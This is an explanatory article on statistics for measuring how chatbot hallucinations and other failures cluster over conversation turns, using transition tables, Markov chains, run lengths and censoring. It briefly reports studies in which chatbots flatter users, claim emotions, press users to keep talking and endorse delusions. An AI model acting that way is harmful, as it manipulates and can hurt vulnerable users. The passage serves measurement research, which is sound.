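# Persistence, dwell time and ordered future risk: measuring how hallucinations unfold over long chatbot conversations

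## What does the order of a chatbot's errors tell us?

A chatbot answers a person's messages with text from a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Some of that text is false, and it usually reads as smoothly as the rest. People who test chatbots mostly report an error rate, the share of answers that contain an error. Error rates are easy to understand and compare, but they leave out the order in which the errors occurred. Persistence, dwell time and ordered future risk are three measures that account for this order by treating a conversation as a sequence of turns, some with errors and some without.

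### From a conversation to a row of 0s and 1s

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it, so a conversation of 12 turns has 24 messages. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that are supposed to follow a set procedure, instead counts each speaker's message as a separate turn. An error at position 10 in its numbering therefore falls in the fifth exchange if the user spoke first.

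Turns are connected because the model processes the whole conversation again before each reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that each request carries the full history. Anthropic, in a beta feature, and OpenAI can also store the history on their own servers. Programmers then don't have to resend old messages, but the model still has to process them, and OpenAI bills for all the earlier text as input at every turn. A false statement in the third reply is therefore part of the input for every later reply, until the conversation outgrows the context window (the most text a model can handle in one request) and software has to cut or condense the older turns.

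Errors can also carry forward through the user. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, points out that each reply shapes the user's next message, and that the next reply depends on both. Someone who believes a wrong answer may well base the next question on it.

The errors these measures count are hallucinations, meaning factual claims that are false or have no support in the model's sources or context. Those are two different tests, and researchers have used the word for both. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. Later work mostly uses it for claims that are wrong about the world.

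Liu and colleagues give an example in which the two tests produce different results. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation declare what it treats as the truth and which source takes precedence in a conflict. They would also mark a claim that nobody can check as "unknown", not automatically as a hallucination. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, instead defines hallucination by whether a claim is supported, and excludes reasoning mistakes such as 1+1=3.

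Some studies measure failures, a wider category that covers hallucinations and other faults such as contradictions, non-answers and replies too incomplete to use. *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Failure in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers* (Pendyala, preprint, March 2026), which tested persistence, dwell and ordered future risk together under those names, counts hallucination as one of nine kinds of failure. This matters when reading results, because a chatbot that dodges the question four times in a row has produced four failures, possibly without making a false claim.

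Once an error has been defined, each turn with an error gets a 1 and each clean turn gets a 0. This is crude, since a reply with one wrong date and an entirely invented reply both get a 1. It also requires a person or a program to judge every turn.

Human reviewers can judge each turn in light of the whole preceding dialogue. They did so in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), a study in which healthcare professionals questioned a database through a chatbot, and found 134 of 186 turns correct. The errors were wrong database queries and results, so they were failures in the wide sense and not necessarily hallucinations. But human judgement is slow. Two postgraduate students who checked the HalluHard judge needed around 10 hours for some 120 claims, because they first had to understand the academic papers the chatbot had cited.

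The cheapest method is string matching, where a program looks for the expected words in the reply. It works best for short factual questions. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) labelled trivia answers this way and used lists of telltale phrases to spot refusals and flattery. They reviewed 900 random examples by hand and found that the program had misclassified 6.5% on average.

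In open-ended conversation, where answers can't be checked against a fixed string, researchers often use another language model to label the responses. Pendyala used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had people check samples of its labels. A model can label thousands of turns, but it also makes mistakes, and the resulting row of 0s and 1s doesn't show how reliable the labeller was.

### Two conversations with the same error rate

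Here are two invented conversations of 12 turns each. They have the same number of errors.

| Conversation | Turns 1 to 12 | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 010010010010 | 4 | 33% |
| Clustered | 000011110000 | 4 | 33% |

The two conversations have the same error rate, so a benchmark that reports only the rate would give them the same score, but a user would hardly consider them equal. In the scattered conversation, a correct answer follows every error. In the clustered conversation, the user gets four correct answers, which is about enough to start trusting the chatbot, and then wrong answers from turn 5 to turn 8.

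Real conversations contain something like the clustered pattern. Reviewers in the clinical database study traced about a quarter of the 52 incorrect turns to an error that had spread from earlier in the conversation. In such a case, a user who misses the original mistake may not realize that several later results are also unreliable.

The order of errors also matters for testing. The usual statistical methods treat each answer as an independent trial. But four errors in a row may all come from one mistake, in which case 12 turns provide less information than 12 unrelated tests. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* that ignoring this dependence between answers can make estimates of a model's reliability overconfident.

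The two sequences raise three questions. Persistence concerns whether an error is more likely right after another error than we would expect from the error rate alone. Dwell time is the number of turns an unreliable stretch lasts. Ordered future risk concerns whether an error is more likely at some point in the next several turns when a conversation looks worse now.

Answering the question about future risk requires a measure of how unreliable a conversation looks at a given turn, which the 0s and 1s do not provide. An analyst therefore assigns each turn a risk state, such as low, intermediate or high, based on observable signs of unreliability. A reply might show such signs if it strays from the question or offers no justification, even if it contains no outright error.

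### Conditional probability, Markov chains and hidden states

Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. For example, rain is usually more likely given a black sky than on a random day. For a chatbot, the plain probability of an error is its error rate. The most important conditional probability here is the chance of an error given an error on the previous turn.

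The invented conversations show how far apart the two can be. In the clustered one, each of the four errors has a turn after it, and three of those four following turns are also errors: 75%, against an error rate of 33%. In the scattered one the figure is zero out of four. (Nobody should estimate anything from 12 turns. The point is only that the same error rate can sit on top of very different conditional probabilities.)

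A Markov chain turns this into a small model of a whole conversation. It has a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of what comes next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, compares this to predicting tomorrow's weather from today's without looking at yesterday's. Chatbot errors need only two states, clean and error.

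A two-state chain works like two weighted coins. One decides whether an error follows a clean turn, and the other decides whether an error follows a turn with an error. If both coins have the same weighting, the previous turn makes no difference. If the second coin comes up "error" more often, errors will tend to cluster. The chain makes the strong assumption that nothing else affects the next turn. In the clustered conversation, it gives the same chance of another error after turn 8, the last of four bad turns, as after turn 5, the first. A real conversation might well get harder to rescue the longer it has gone wrong, and a two-state chain would miss this.

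The chain also treats the errors as the state of the conversation. It often seems more natural to think of a conversation as being in good or bad shape, and of errors as symptoms. The conversation's condition is then a hidden state, which nobody observes directly and which has to be inferred from what it produces. Jurafsky and Martin borrow an example from the computer scientist Jason Eisner. A climatologist in 2799 can find no weather records for Baltimore in the summer of 2020, but finds Eisner's diary, which lists how many ice creams he ate each day. In the textbook's numbers, he eats three with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one, so a single entry of three suggests, but doesn't prove, that the day was hot. A hot day is also more likely than not to follow a hot day, so the neighbouring entries are further evidence of that day's weather.

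For a chatbot, the diary is the row of 0s and 1s and the weather is the condition of the conversation. Errors are more common when the condition is bad, but a bad stretch can still include a correct answer. In a plain two-state chain, the sequence 11011 is two short runs of errors with a recovery between them, but in a model with a hidden state it could be one bad stretch of five turns with a lucky answer in the middle. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues model LLM sessions with a hidden state that moves from one task to the next. They note that their states have no physical meaning fixed in advance, so an analyst has to work out afterwards what each one might correspond to.

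(The terms can mislead here. Pendyala calls the risk states in the preprint "latent", which is another word for hidden, but the method computes them directly from visible features of the replies.)

Edgar Gilbert's *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel* (1960) took this approach to communication channels where radio static or switching noise makes errors arrive in bursts, a pattern that independent trials fail to reproduce. His model switches between a good state and a bad one, and errors occur only in the bad one.

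### The same ideas under other names

Chatbot researchers have arrived at several of these statistics separately, and their terms are inconsistent. Schessl measures persistence as "lag-1 autocorrelation", the correlation between a series and the same series one turn earlier, though the labels in that study mark manipulative behaviour, not factual errors. Simhi and colleagues use a two-state Markov chain to measure what they call "carryover effects". That term suggests that the earlier error causes the later one, but a run of hard questions could produce the same clustering even if it didn't.

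*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) also uses a two-state chain, for models that have to reconsider the same question repeatedly. Its headline statistic, "stationary accuracy", is the share of correct answers on which the chain settles in the long run. Although this statistic comes from a model of order, it is just one minus the long-run error rate.

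Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, take their terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. They start from a correct answer, have a simulated user push back for up to eight rounds, and record when the model first answers incorrectly. This separates whether a conversation fails from when it fails, which is similar to future risk. Because they stop measuring at the first error, they don't capture how long the model then stays wrong.

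Studies can use the same word to describe errors at different scales. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses "persistence" for the chance that one hallucinated token (a word or piece of a word) follows another. The hallucinated spans in its data average about 11 tokens, roughly a phrase or a short sentence. A whole span can fit inside one reply, which a study of turns would record as a single 1.

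## What does it mean for an error to persist?

Suppose someone planning a trip asks a chatbot about a small museum. The chatbot says the museum closes on Mondays, when it closes on Tuesdays, and two turns later it repeats the same false claim by suggesting an itinerary that avoids Monday for that reason. In another version of the conversation, the chatbot gets the closing day wrong and then makes a new error, inventing a price when the user asks about tickets. Or the museum may be so obscure that the model's training text barely mentions it. Then nearly everything the chatbot writes about it is a guess, and errors will keep appearing until the user changes the subject, whether or not any of them leads to the next.

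People could reasonably call all of these cases persistence, and they can all produce the same row of 0s and 1s, so telling them apart requires different data.

### Repeated claims, new errors and lasting conditions

To find out whether a chatbot repeats a false claim, a researcher needs the wording of each claim and a way to match claims across turns. Error labels aren't enough, because two consecutive turns marked as errors could contain the same falsehood or two unrelated ones. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) separates a transient hallucination, which the model corrects within a turn, from a persistent one, and proposes checking whether the false content is still there several turns later. The researcher also needs an outside source of truth, such as a trusted reference answer, because a model can repeat a falsehood as steadily as a fact. Cited references are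 easy to match across turns, and Fan and colleagues looked for false ones that reappeared later in HalluHard's conversations. The museum itinerary would be harder to check because it might depend on the closing day without ever mentioning it.

Some researchers match the type of error instead of the exact claim. *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026) does this for models that translate plain-language questions into database queries. An error is recurrent if its category appeared before the final query, and emergent if its category first appears in that query. Recurrence was generally higher and emergence lower when the model had the conversation history, so whether history appears to help depends on the measure. The recurrent errors might come from a misreading of the question that the model never corrected, but the study could not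 rule out other explanations.

Measuring whether errors follow errors requires only one label per turn, in order, with a mark where each conversation ends. Most of the statistics below use only this data. They don't show whether the second error is new, since a turn that repeats an earlier false claim also gets a 1.

A lasting condition, the hidden state of the previous section, is the hardest to establish. A researcher can try to measure the suspected cause, for example by rating how obscure each topic is, or can infer the condition from long sequences of labels. One clue is whether turns before the latest one still affect the risk of error. In a two-state Markov chain, the risk depends only on the latest turn, so an error has no further effect once a correct answer follows it. But a chatbot that is guessing about an obscure museum is still guessing after one lucky answer. An error should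 then be more likely after "error, clean" than after "clean, clean".

Such models need a lot of data. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used 390,447 messages from just 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, every delusional message adds to an unobserved influence on later messages, which then fades. The influence of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later ones took about 2.5 chatbot messages to fall by half, while the user's influence on the chatbot took about 0.5. The model calculates this influence only from earlier labelled messages, so the effect of something else that lasted, such as a user's worsening illness, could be mistaken for the influence of past delusional messages. Mehta and colleagues describe dependence over time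 as necessary but not sufficient for a causal influence.

### The transition table

The simplest way to measure persistence from labels is to count how often each label follows a 0 and how often it follows a 1. The clustered conversation from the previous section, 000011110000, has 12 turns and therefore 11 transitions from one turn to the next.

| | Next turn clean | Next turn has an error |
|---|---|---|
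| After a clean turn | 6 | 1 |
| After a turn with an error | 1 | 3 |

Two probabilities summarise this transition table: a is the chance of an error after a clean turn, and b is the chance of an error after a turn with an error. Here a is 1/7 (0.14) and b is 3/4. In the scattered conversation, 010010010010, b is 0 and a is 4/7 (0.57), because errors followed four of the seven clean turns that had a turn after them.

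The natural measure of persistence is the difference b − a, which is 0.61 in the clustered conversation and −0.57 in the scattered one. A negative value means recoveries tend to follow errors.

The difference b − a is also the lag-one correlation, the ordinary correlation between each turn's label and the next one's. Call the long-run error rate p. Every error follows either an error or a clean turn, so p = pb + (1 − p)a. The chance that two neighbouring turns both have errors is pb, and it would be p² if they were independent. The gap between the two, pb − p², equals p(1 − p)(b − a). Dividing this by the variance of a single label, p(1 − p), gives a correlation of b − a.

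In a two-state chain, the lag-one correlation, b − a, also determines how fast the effect of an error fades. Compared with a clean turn, an error raises the chance of an error by b − a at the next turn, (b − a)² two turns ahead, (b − a)³ three turns ahead, and so on. With a correlation of 0.12, the increase is 12 percentage points at the next turn, 1.4 at the second and 0.2 at the third. With a correlation of 0.61, it is still about 22 points at the third turn.

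Simhi and colleagues report persistence as a trace, the sum of the table's diagonal after the counts are converted to probabilities. The diagonal holds the probability of staying clean, 1 − a, and the probability of staying in error, b. Their sum is 1 + (b − a), or one plus the lag-one correlation. The trace is 1.61 for the clustered conversation and 0.43 for the scattered one. A trace of 1 means no persistence, so a trace of 1.12 is a fairly small effect.

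### Difference, ratio or lift?

A researcher can also divide b by a instead of subtracting a from b. The ratio b/a compares the chance of an error after an error with the chance after a clean turn. Lift divides b by the overall error rate. All three statistics lead to the same conclusion about whether errors persist, but they can differ in how much persistence they show.

Two published pairs of values from the trivia conversations of Simhi and colleagues, averaged over three models, show this well. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, b was 0.74 and a was 0.62. On questions from TriviaQA, b was 0.44 and a was 0.32. The last three columns of this table are calculated from those figures and from the invented conversations, and Simhi and colleagues do not report them.

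| Data | a | b | Difference | Ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered conversation | 0.57 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Clustered conversation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.38 | 1.21 |

(For the two trivia datasets, the lift uses the long-run error rates that a and b imply, about 70% and 36%. Simhi and colleagues give the traces as 1.13 and 1.12, and the mismatch with a difference of 0.12 in both is presumably rounding.)

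In both datasets, an error is 12 percentage points more likely after another error than after a clean turn, so persistence measured as a difference is the same. Persistence measured as a ratio is clearly higher on TriviaQA, where an error is 38% more likely after another error, compared with 19% on Natural Questions.

But the ratio can rank datasets differently depending on whether a researcher counts errors or correct answers. On Natural Questions, the chance of a correct answer is 0.38 after a correct answer and 0.26 after an error, a ratio of 1.46. On TriviaQA, the chances are 0.68 and 0.56, a ratio of 1.21. By this ratio, Natural Questions has more persistence than TriviaQA, but counting errors reverses the order. The difference between the two chances is 0.12 on both datasets whichever outcome the researcher counts, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing datasets with very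 different error rates.

The ratio does have its uses. If errors are rare, say 1% after a clean turn and 5% after an error, the difference of 4 points sounds negligible, and someone monitoring a chatbot would probably rather know that the risk has become five times as high. (With no errors at all after clean turns, the ratio has no value, because it would require dividing by zero.)

Lift can't be higher than one divided by the error rate, because b can't be higher than 1. It can reach 20 when 5% of turns contain errors, but only 2 when half do, even if the chatbot never recovers from an error. The comparison group for lift also includes the turns that follow errors, which pulls lift towards 1 when errors are common. That is why the clustered conversation has a ratio of 5.25 but a lift of only 2.25.

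None of these statistics can replace the pair a and b. Readers can use a and b to work out the difference, the ratio and the long-run error rate, and from that rate the lift, but they can't recover the rest from a ratio or a lift alone.

### A ratio over three later turns

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of undesirable social behaviour in chatbots, uses a ratio called persistence relative risk. The benchmark covers violations of a design code that forbids, for example, flattery, claims to have feelings and tactics for prolonging a conversation. Most of these violations aren't hallucinations, though one, inventing a personal life, comes close.

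Huang and colleagues took 90 opening messages, ten for each of nine rules in the code, and the first replies from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. A fourth model, which saw the conversation but was told nothing about the rules, then played the user for three more exchanges. This produced 270 four-turn conversations. Each opening message had already been labelled with the rules it tended to make models break, and they treated each pairing of a conversation and a labelled rule as one case, for a total of 1,125.

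When the first reply broke the rule, at least one of the next three replies broke it again in 82.4% of cases, compared with 45.9% when the first reply did not break it, a ratio of 1.79. The judge was always a model from a different company than the one whose model wrote the reply. When a single model judged all the conversations instead, the ratio ranged from 1.73 to 1.92, depending on the judge. The Gemini 2.0 Flash conversations are weaker evidence because Google had withdrawn that model by then, so Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies after the first.

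The ratio covers three later turns, so it is closer to a measure of future risk than to b/a. The nearest equivalents of b and a are the violation rates at the second turn alone, which were 69.1% after a violation and 25.6% after a clean reply. The ratio calculated from these rates is 2.70, and the difference is 43.5 points. The ratio over three turns is lower mainly because the higher rate had less room to grow. Over two more turns, the higher rate rose from 69% to 82%, while the lower rate rose from 26% to 46%. Ratios over windows of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even within one experiment.

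The later turns also hint at which kind of persistence this is. If only the latest turn mattered, and a and b stayed the same throughout, the gap of 43.5 points would shrink to about 8 points by the fourth turn (0.435 cubed). In the experiment, the gap at the fourth turn was still 36 points, with violation rates of 67.5% and 31.5%. This comparison with a Markov chain is calculated from the published rates and is not part of the study. The first reply was therefore far more informative about the fourth turn than it would be if each violation only led to the next. Something about the case seems to last, most likely the opening message, perhaps together with the model's tendencies in answering it. Huang and colleagues also write that their opening messages keep eliciting violations after the first turn.

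### Lift in conversations linked to delusions

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) used lift in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study. They wanted to monitor chatbots for behaviour that might harm users psychologically. Harm depends on the user and may take many conversations to develop, so they looked for eight risk factors that a program can detect in a single reply. Four are claims by the chatbot to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. The other four are pressing the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake (attachment reinforcement), presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising unconditional agreement and helping to violate someone's privacy.

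Their detector first uses a lightweight classifier to pick out suspicious replies, then a language model to confirm or reject each suspicion. On test replies with human labels, 86% of its detections were right and it found 76% of the true cases, averaged over the eight factors. The team then ran it on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations in DelusionEval, a collection of chats with signs of delusional thinking. It flagged at least one factor in 14.9% of the replies.

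After a reply with a given risk factor, the same factor was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as common in the next reply as in the data overall. The ratio was lowest for claims to have emotions and highest for attachment reinforcement. Akpinar and colleagues left out privacy violations, which were too rare for a stable estimate.

These values can be so high only because each behaviour is rare. In the clinical database study from the previous section, 52 of 186 turns were wrong, so lift could not exceed about 3.6, roughly the lowest value in DelusionEval. The higher values in DelusionEval therefore do not show that claims of emotion persist more than database errors do.

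Lift also doesn't measure how often the behaviour recurs. If attachment reinforcement occurred in 2% of replies, a lift of 7.3 would mean that the next reply repeated it about 15% of the time. If it occurred in 10%, the same lift would mean 73%. These 2% and 10% rates are made up, but they show that a lift of 7.3 could describe a chatbot that usually stops after one such reply or one that usually carries on.

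Multiples of a baseline don't always measure the same thing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which studied the group of users from whom the DelusionEval chats come, found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages. This is close to the 7.3 above, but it measures the chatbot's response to the user, not the persistence of the chatbot's own behaviour, and it covers three messages instead of one reply. The accompanying chart also describes its comparisons as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio is higher than the lift for anything more likely than its baseline.

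### Could the order be chance?

Even if the previous turn makes no difference, b and a will rarely be exactly equal in a finite set of conversations. The chi-square test of independence checks whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. It uses the totals of the transition table to calculate the count expected in each cell if the turns were independent. In the clustered conversation, 4 of the 11 transitions start from an error and 4 end in one, so the expected number of transitions from error to error is 4 × 4 / 11, or about 1.5. The observed number is 3. The test squares the gap between the observed and expected counts in each cell, divides by the expected count and adds up the results, which gives 4.05 here. For a table with two states, values above 3.84 should occur in only about 5% of samples if the turns are independent.

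So the clustered conversation barely passes, and the test isn't reliable with so few turns. (A common rule of thumb is that every cell should have an expected count of at least five.) A shuffling test works better here. It repeatedly rearranges the same turns at random and counts how often the result is at least as clustered as the original. With 4 errors in 12 turns there are only 495 possible arrangements, so one can check them all. All four errors are consecutive in 9 of them, so the probability of clustering this strong by chance is 1.8%. About a quarter of the arrangements (126 of 495) have no two errors in a row, so the scattered conversation's b of 0 is weak evidence of anything, even though that conversation looks just as orderly.

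Even a small effect can be statistically significant if there are enough transitions. For two states, the chi-square value is roughly the number of transitions times the square of the lag-one correlation. A correlation of 0.12 therefore becomes significant with about 270 transitions, and a correlation of 0.03, which hardly anyone would notice in practice, becomes significant with about 4,300.

A bigger problem is that conversations differ. Suppose that in one conversation out of ten the chatbot makes an error in half of its replies, purely at random, and that in the other nine it makes none. No turn affects the next. An analyst who pools all the turns will find an error rate of 5%, a b of 50% and an a of about 2.6%. The lag-one correlation is 0.47, the lift is 10 and the ratio is 19. A chi-square test on a reasonably large sample will correctly reject independence, because errors occur only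 in the bad conversations, where another error is more likely. Akpinar and colleagues compare each factor with its overall rate in the data, so differences of this kind could account for part of their lift, perhaps a large part.

Shuffling can deal with this if the analyst rearranges turns only within each conversation. Each conversation then keeps its own number of errors, and the analyst tests only whether errors cluster within conversations. Clustering could still come from a run of hard questions or an error rate that rises towards the end, rather than from carryover.

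The tests also work for risk states. Pendyala applied the chi-square test to transitions between three of them, found that neighbouring turns were far from independent, and took this as evidence that the states are more than arbitrary bins imposed on noisy data. That conclusion seems too strong. If a chatbot's replies get gradually longer and someone sorts them into short, medium and long, neighbouring replies will usually fall into the same bin, and the test will reject independence even though the bins are arbitrary. Rejection shows that the quantity being sorted has some continuity from turn to turn, but not that it has anything to do with errors.

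Failing to reject independence is also weak evidence that turns are independent. The conversation may have too few turns to reveal dependence, or the dependence may span more than one step. In a conversation that repeats the pattern 0011, an error follows half of the clean turns and half of the errors. So a and b are equal and the lag-one correlation is zero, even though the last two turns completely determine the next one.

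## How long does a conversation stay unreliable?

Persistence compares one turn with the next, but a user who has just received a wrong answer may care more about how many more will follow. Counting runs helps to estimate that number. A run is an unbroken series of turns in the same state, and its dwell time is its length in turns.

The scattered conversation, 010010010010, has four error runs of one turn each, so its mean error run is 1 turn. The clustered conversation, 000011110000, has a single error run of 4 turns. Clean runs average 1.6 turns in the scattered conversation and 4 in the clustered one. A run ends when its conversation ends, so joining conversations before counting will create long runs that no user experienced.

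### The mean length of an error run

In a two-state Markov chain, the length of an error run depends only on b, the chance that another error follows an error. A run lasts exactly one turn with probability 1 − b. It lasts two turns if one more error comes before a clean turn, with probability b(1 − b), and k turns with probability bᵏ⁻¹(1 − b). This is the geometric distribution, in which each length is b times as likely as the one before.

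Let m be the mean length of an error run. Every run contains at least one error, and with probability b another follows. Because the chain's next state depends only on its current one, the rest of the run then has mean length m, just like a new run. So m = 1 + bm, which gives m = 1/(1 − b). This is 4 turns for the clustered conversation, where b is 3/4, and 1 turn for the scattered one, where b is 0. Both match the direct count.

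A single run can be much shorter or longer than the mean. If b is 0.74, the mean is 3.8 turns, but 26% of runs end after one turn and 7% last for ten or more. In a geometric distribution, one turn is the most common length, however long the mean. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) uses a chain that stays in its state with probability 0.9. The mean stay is ten steps, but the most likely stay is one step, with a probability of 10%.

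With b at 0.74, a user who has just received a wrong answer can expect an average of 2.8 more in a row. The chain is memoryless, so this average is the same after the first wrong answer as after the eighth.

### Long runs without persistence

If errors come in random order, the chance of an error after an error is the error rate p, so the mean error run is 1/(1 − p) turns. That is 1.5 turns at an error rate of 33%, 2 turns at 50% and 10 turns at 90%. A high error rate therefore produces long runs on average even if each turn is independent of the one before it.

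So a long dwell time may reflect nothing but a high error rate. To find out whether errors cluster, an analyst has to compare the mean run with this random baseline. (In a short conversation the baseline is slightly lower, because the conversation cuts some runs short. Over all 495 ways to arrange 4 errors in 12 turns, the mean error run averages 1.44 turns instead of 1.5.)

The transition probabilities that Simhi and colleagues published for three models show how much this matters. The refusals in the table are replies to SORRY-Bench, a set of mostly harmful requests that developers usually want models to refuse. They are useful here because they persist far more than trivia errors do. The columns after a and b are calculations from the published figures, not results of the study.

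| Data | a | b | Share of turns | Mean run | Random baseline | Mean run ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, Natural Questions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 70% | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.14 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.44 | 36% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.14 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 0.33 | 0.90 | 77% | 10 | 4.3 | 2.33 |

Error runs are more than twice as long on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA because the error rate is higher. Runs on both datasets are 14% longer than their baselines, so the longer runs on Natural Questions don't show that errors are more persistent there.

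The two ratios agree because, in a two-state chain, the mean run divided by its baseline is always 1/(1 − (b − a)), which depends only on the lag-one correlation, b − a. At any error rate, a correlation of 0.12 makes runs 14% longer than they would be in random order, and a correlation of 0.57 makes them 2.3 times as long. For such a chain, dwell time adds no information beyond a and b, but it is measured in turns, which are easier to picture.

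Simhi and colleagues also ran the Natural Questions conversations with the questions shuffled, so that neighbouring questions had unrelated topics. Both a and b were then 0.68, which means errors showed no persistence. Error runs would still average 3.1 turns, longer than on TriviaQA, where errors do persist.

Long mean runs are also hard to estimate precisely. The value of b for refusals varied by about 0.02 around 0.90, which puts the mean run anywhere between 8.3 and 12.5 turns. The same variation around 0.44 changes the mean run by less than a tenth of a turn.

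With three or more states, each state has its own baseline, which depends on its share of the turns. Pendyala compares the runs of three risk states with a baseline of 1.5 turns, which is correct only if each state holds a third of the turns. In random order, the runs of a state that holds 60% of the turns would average 2.5 turns. Shuffling the labels avoids this problem because it keeps each state's actual share. Pendyala did this in an earlier preprint, *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models*. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026), a study of emotion in medical consultations, gives 1.0 as the mean run under random assignment. That is too low, because runs average one step only if no state ever follows itself.

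### Runs that the end of the conversation cuts off

The conversations in the refusal experiment had 20 turns, so if runs of refusals averaged ten turns, many would still have been going when the conversation ended. If a chain with those values of a and b produced 20-turn conversations, and an analyst treated unfinished runs as ending at the last turn, the mean run of refusals would be about 6.9 turns instead of 10. The random baseline would also fall, from 4.3 turns to 3.7.

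Statisticians call this loss of information censoring. The analyst may know that a run lasted at least four turns, but not how long it would have become. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, explains why analysts underestimate durations if they treat censored durations as complete or leave them out. A censored duration is shorter than the true one, and leaving censored durations out removes mostly long ones, because those are more likely to be cut off.

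Suppose five conversations each contain one error run. Three of the runs end in a clean turn, after 1, 2 and 3 erroneous turns. The other two are still going when their conversations stop, after 2 and 4 erroneous turns. Treating all five as complete gives a mean run length of 2.4 turns, and leaving out the unfinished ones gives 2.0.

A better method is to calculate, for each length, what share of the runs that reached it ended there, counting only runs whose next turn is known.

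| Errors so far | Runs with a known next turn | Runs that ended | Estimated share of runs that last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 53% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 27% |

Four in five runs continue past the first error. Two of the three runs with two errors and a known next turn also continue, so an estimated 53% of runs (80% × 2/3) last longer than two turns. The unfinished run with two errors counts in the first row, where its next turn is known, and then drops out. This calculation is the Kaplan-Meier method, a common tool of survival analysis. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* notes that "death" in Kaplan and Meier's original paper could stand for any event. In *Event history analysis of the duration of online public opinions*, for instance, the event is the end of an online discussion about a health emergency.

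In the example, half of the runs have ended by the third turn, so the median run is 3 turns. The method can't give a mean, because nobody saw the longest run end. The analyst can estimate one by assuming that the chance of recovery is the same after every error. In the table, 3 runs ended in 10 opportunities, so 1 − b is 0.3 and the mean run is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 turns. This is the same b that comes from a transition table, which leaves out the last turn of each conversation because nothing follows it. Calculating the mean run from b therefore accounts for censoring without a separate correction, provided that the chain describes the conversations well.

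Both methods also assume that conversations stop for reasons unrelated to how much longer the run would have lasted. That assumption is safe when an experimenter fixes the number of turns in advance. But real users may well give up on a chatbot because it is stuck. The runs they cut short would then have been unusually long, and the estimate will still be too low.

The start of a run can be missing too. In Pendyala's earlier preprint, each instability score required a window of 10 to 20 turns, so scoring could not begin until that many turns had passed. If a conversation was already in a bad stretch by then, the full length of that first run would be unknown.

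### Picking a run or picking a turn

Suppose a company wants to know how long its chatbot's runs of wrong answers last. A reviewer picks wrong answers at random from the logs, reads the turns around each one and notes the length of the run it belongs to. The average of these lengths will be too high, because a run of four errors is four times as likely to be picked as a run of one.

The scattered and clustered conversations together contain five error runs, four lasting one turn and one lasting four, so the mean run length is 1.6 turns. Half of the eight wrong answers are in the four-turn run, so a reviewer who picks wrong answers at random and measures the run each belongs to would find an average length of 2.5 turns.

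For a Markov chain, the run containing a randomly chosen error in a long conversation lasts 2/(1 − b) − 1 turns on average. The run extends an average of 1/(1 − b) turns forward and the same number backward, and the formula subtracts one because both counts include the chosen turn. When b is 0.74, the run containing a randomly chosen error averages 6.7 turns, while the average over all runs is 3.8. When b is 0.90, these averages are 19 and 10.

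The higher figure measures the length of the run around a typical wrong answer. It would be the right figure for asking how much of users' trouble comes in long stretches. It is misleading only if someone takes it for the length of a typical run, or compares it with the baseline of 1/(1 − p), which also counts each run once. User complaints probably overrepresent long runs too, since these give users more opportunities to complain.

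### Correct answers inside an unreliable stretch

So far, a single correct answer has been enough to end a run. This is reasonable for counting how many wrong answers a user gets in a row, but it splits a bad stretch in two whenever the chatbot makes a lucky guess, as it may have done in the sequence 11011.

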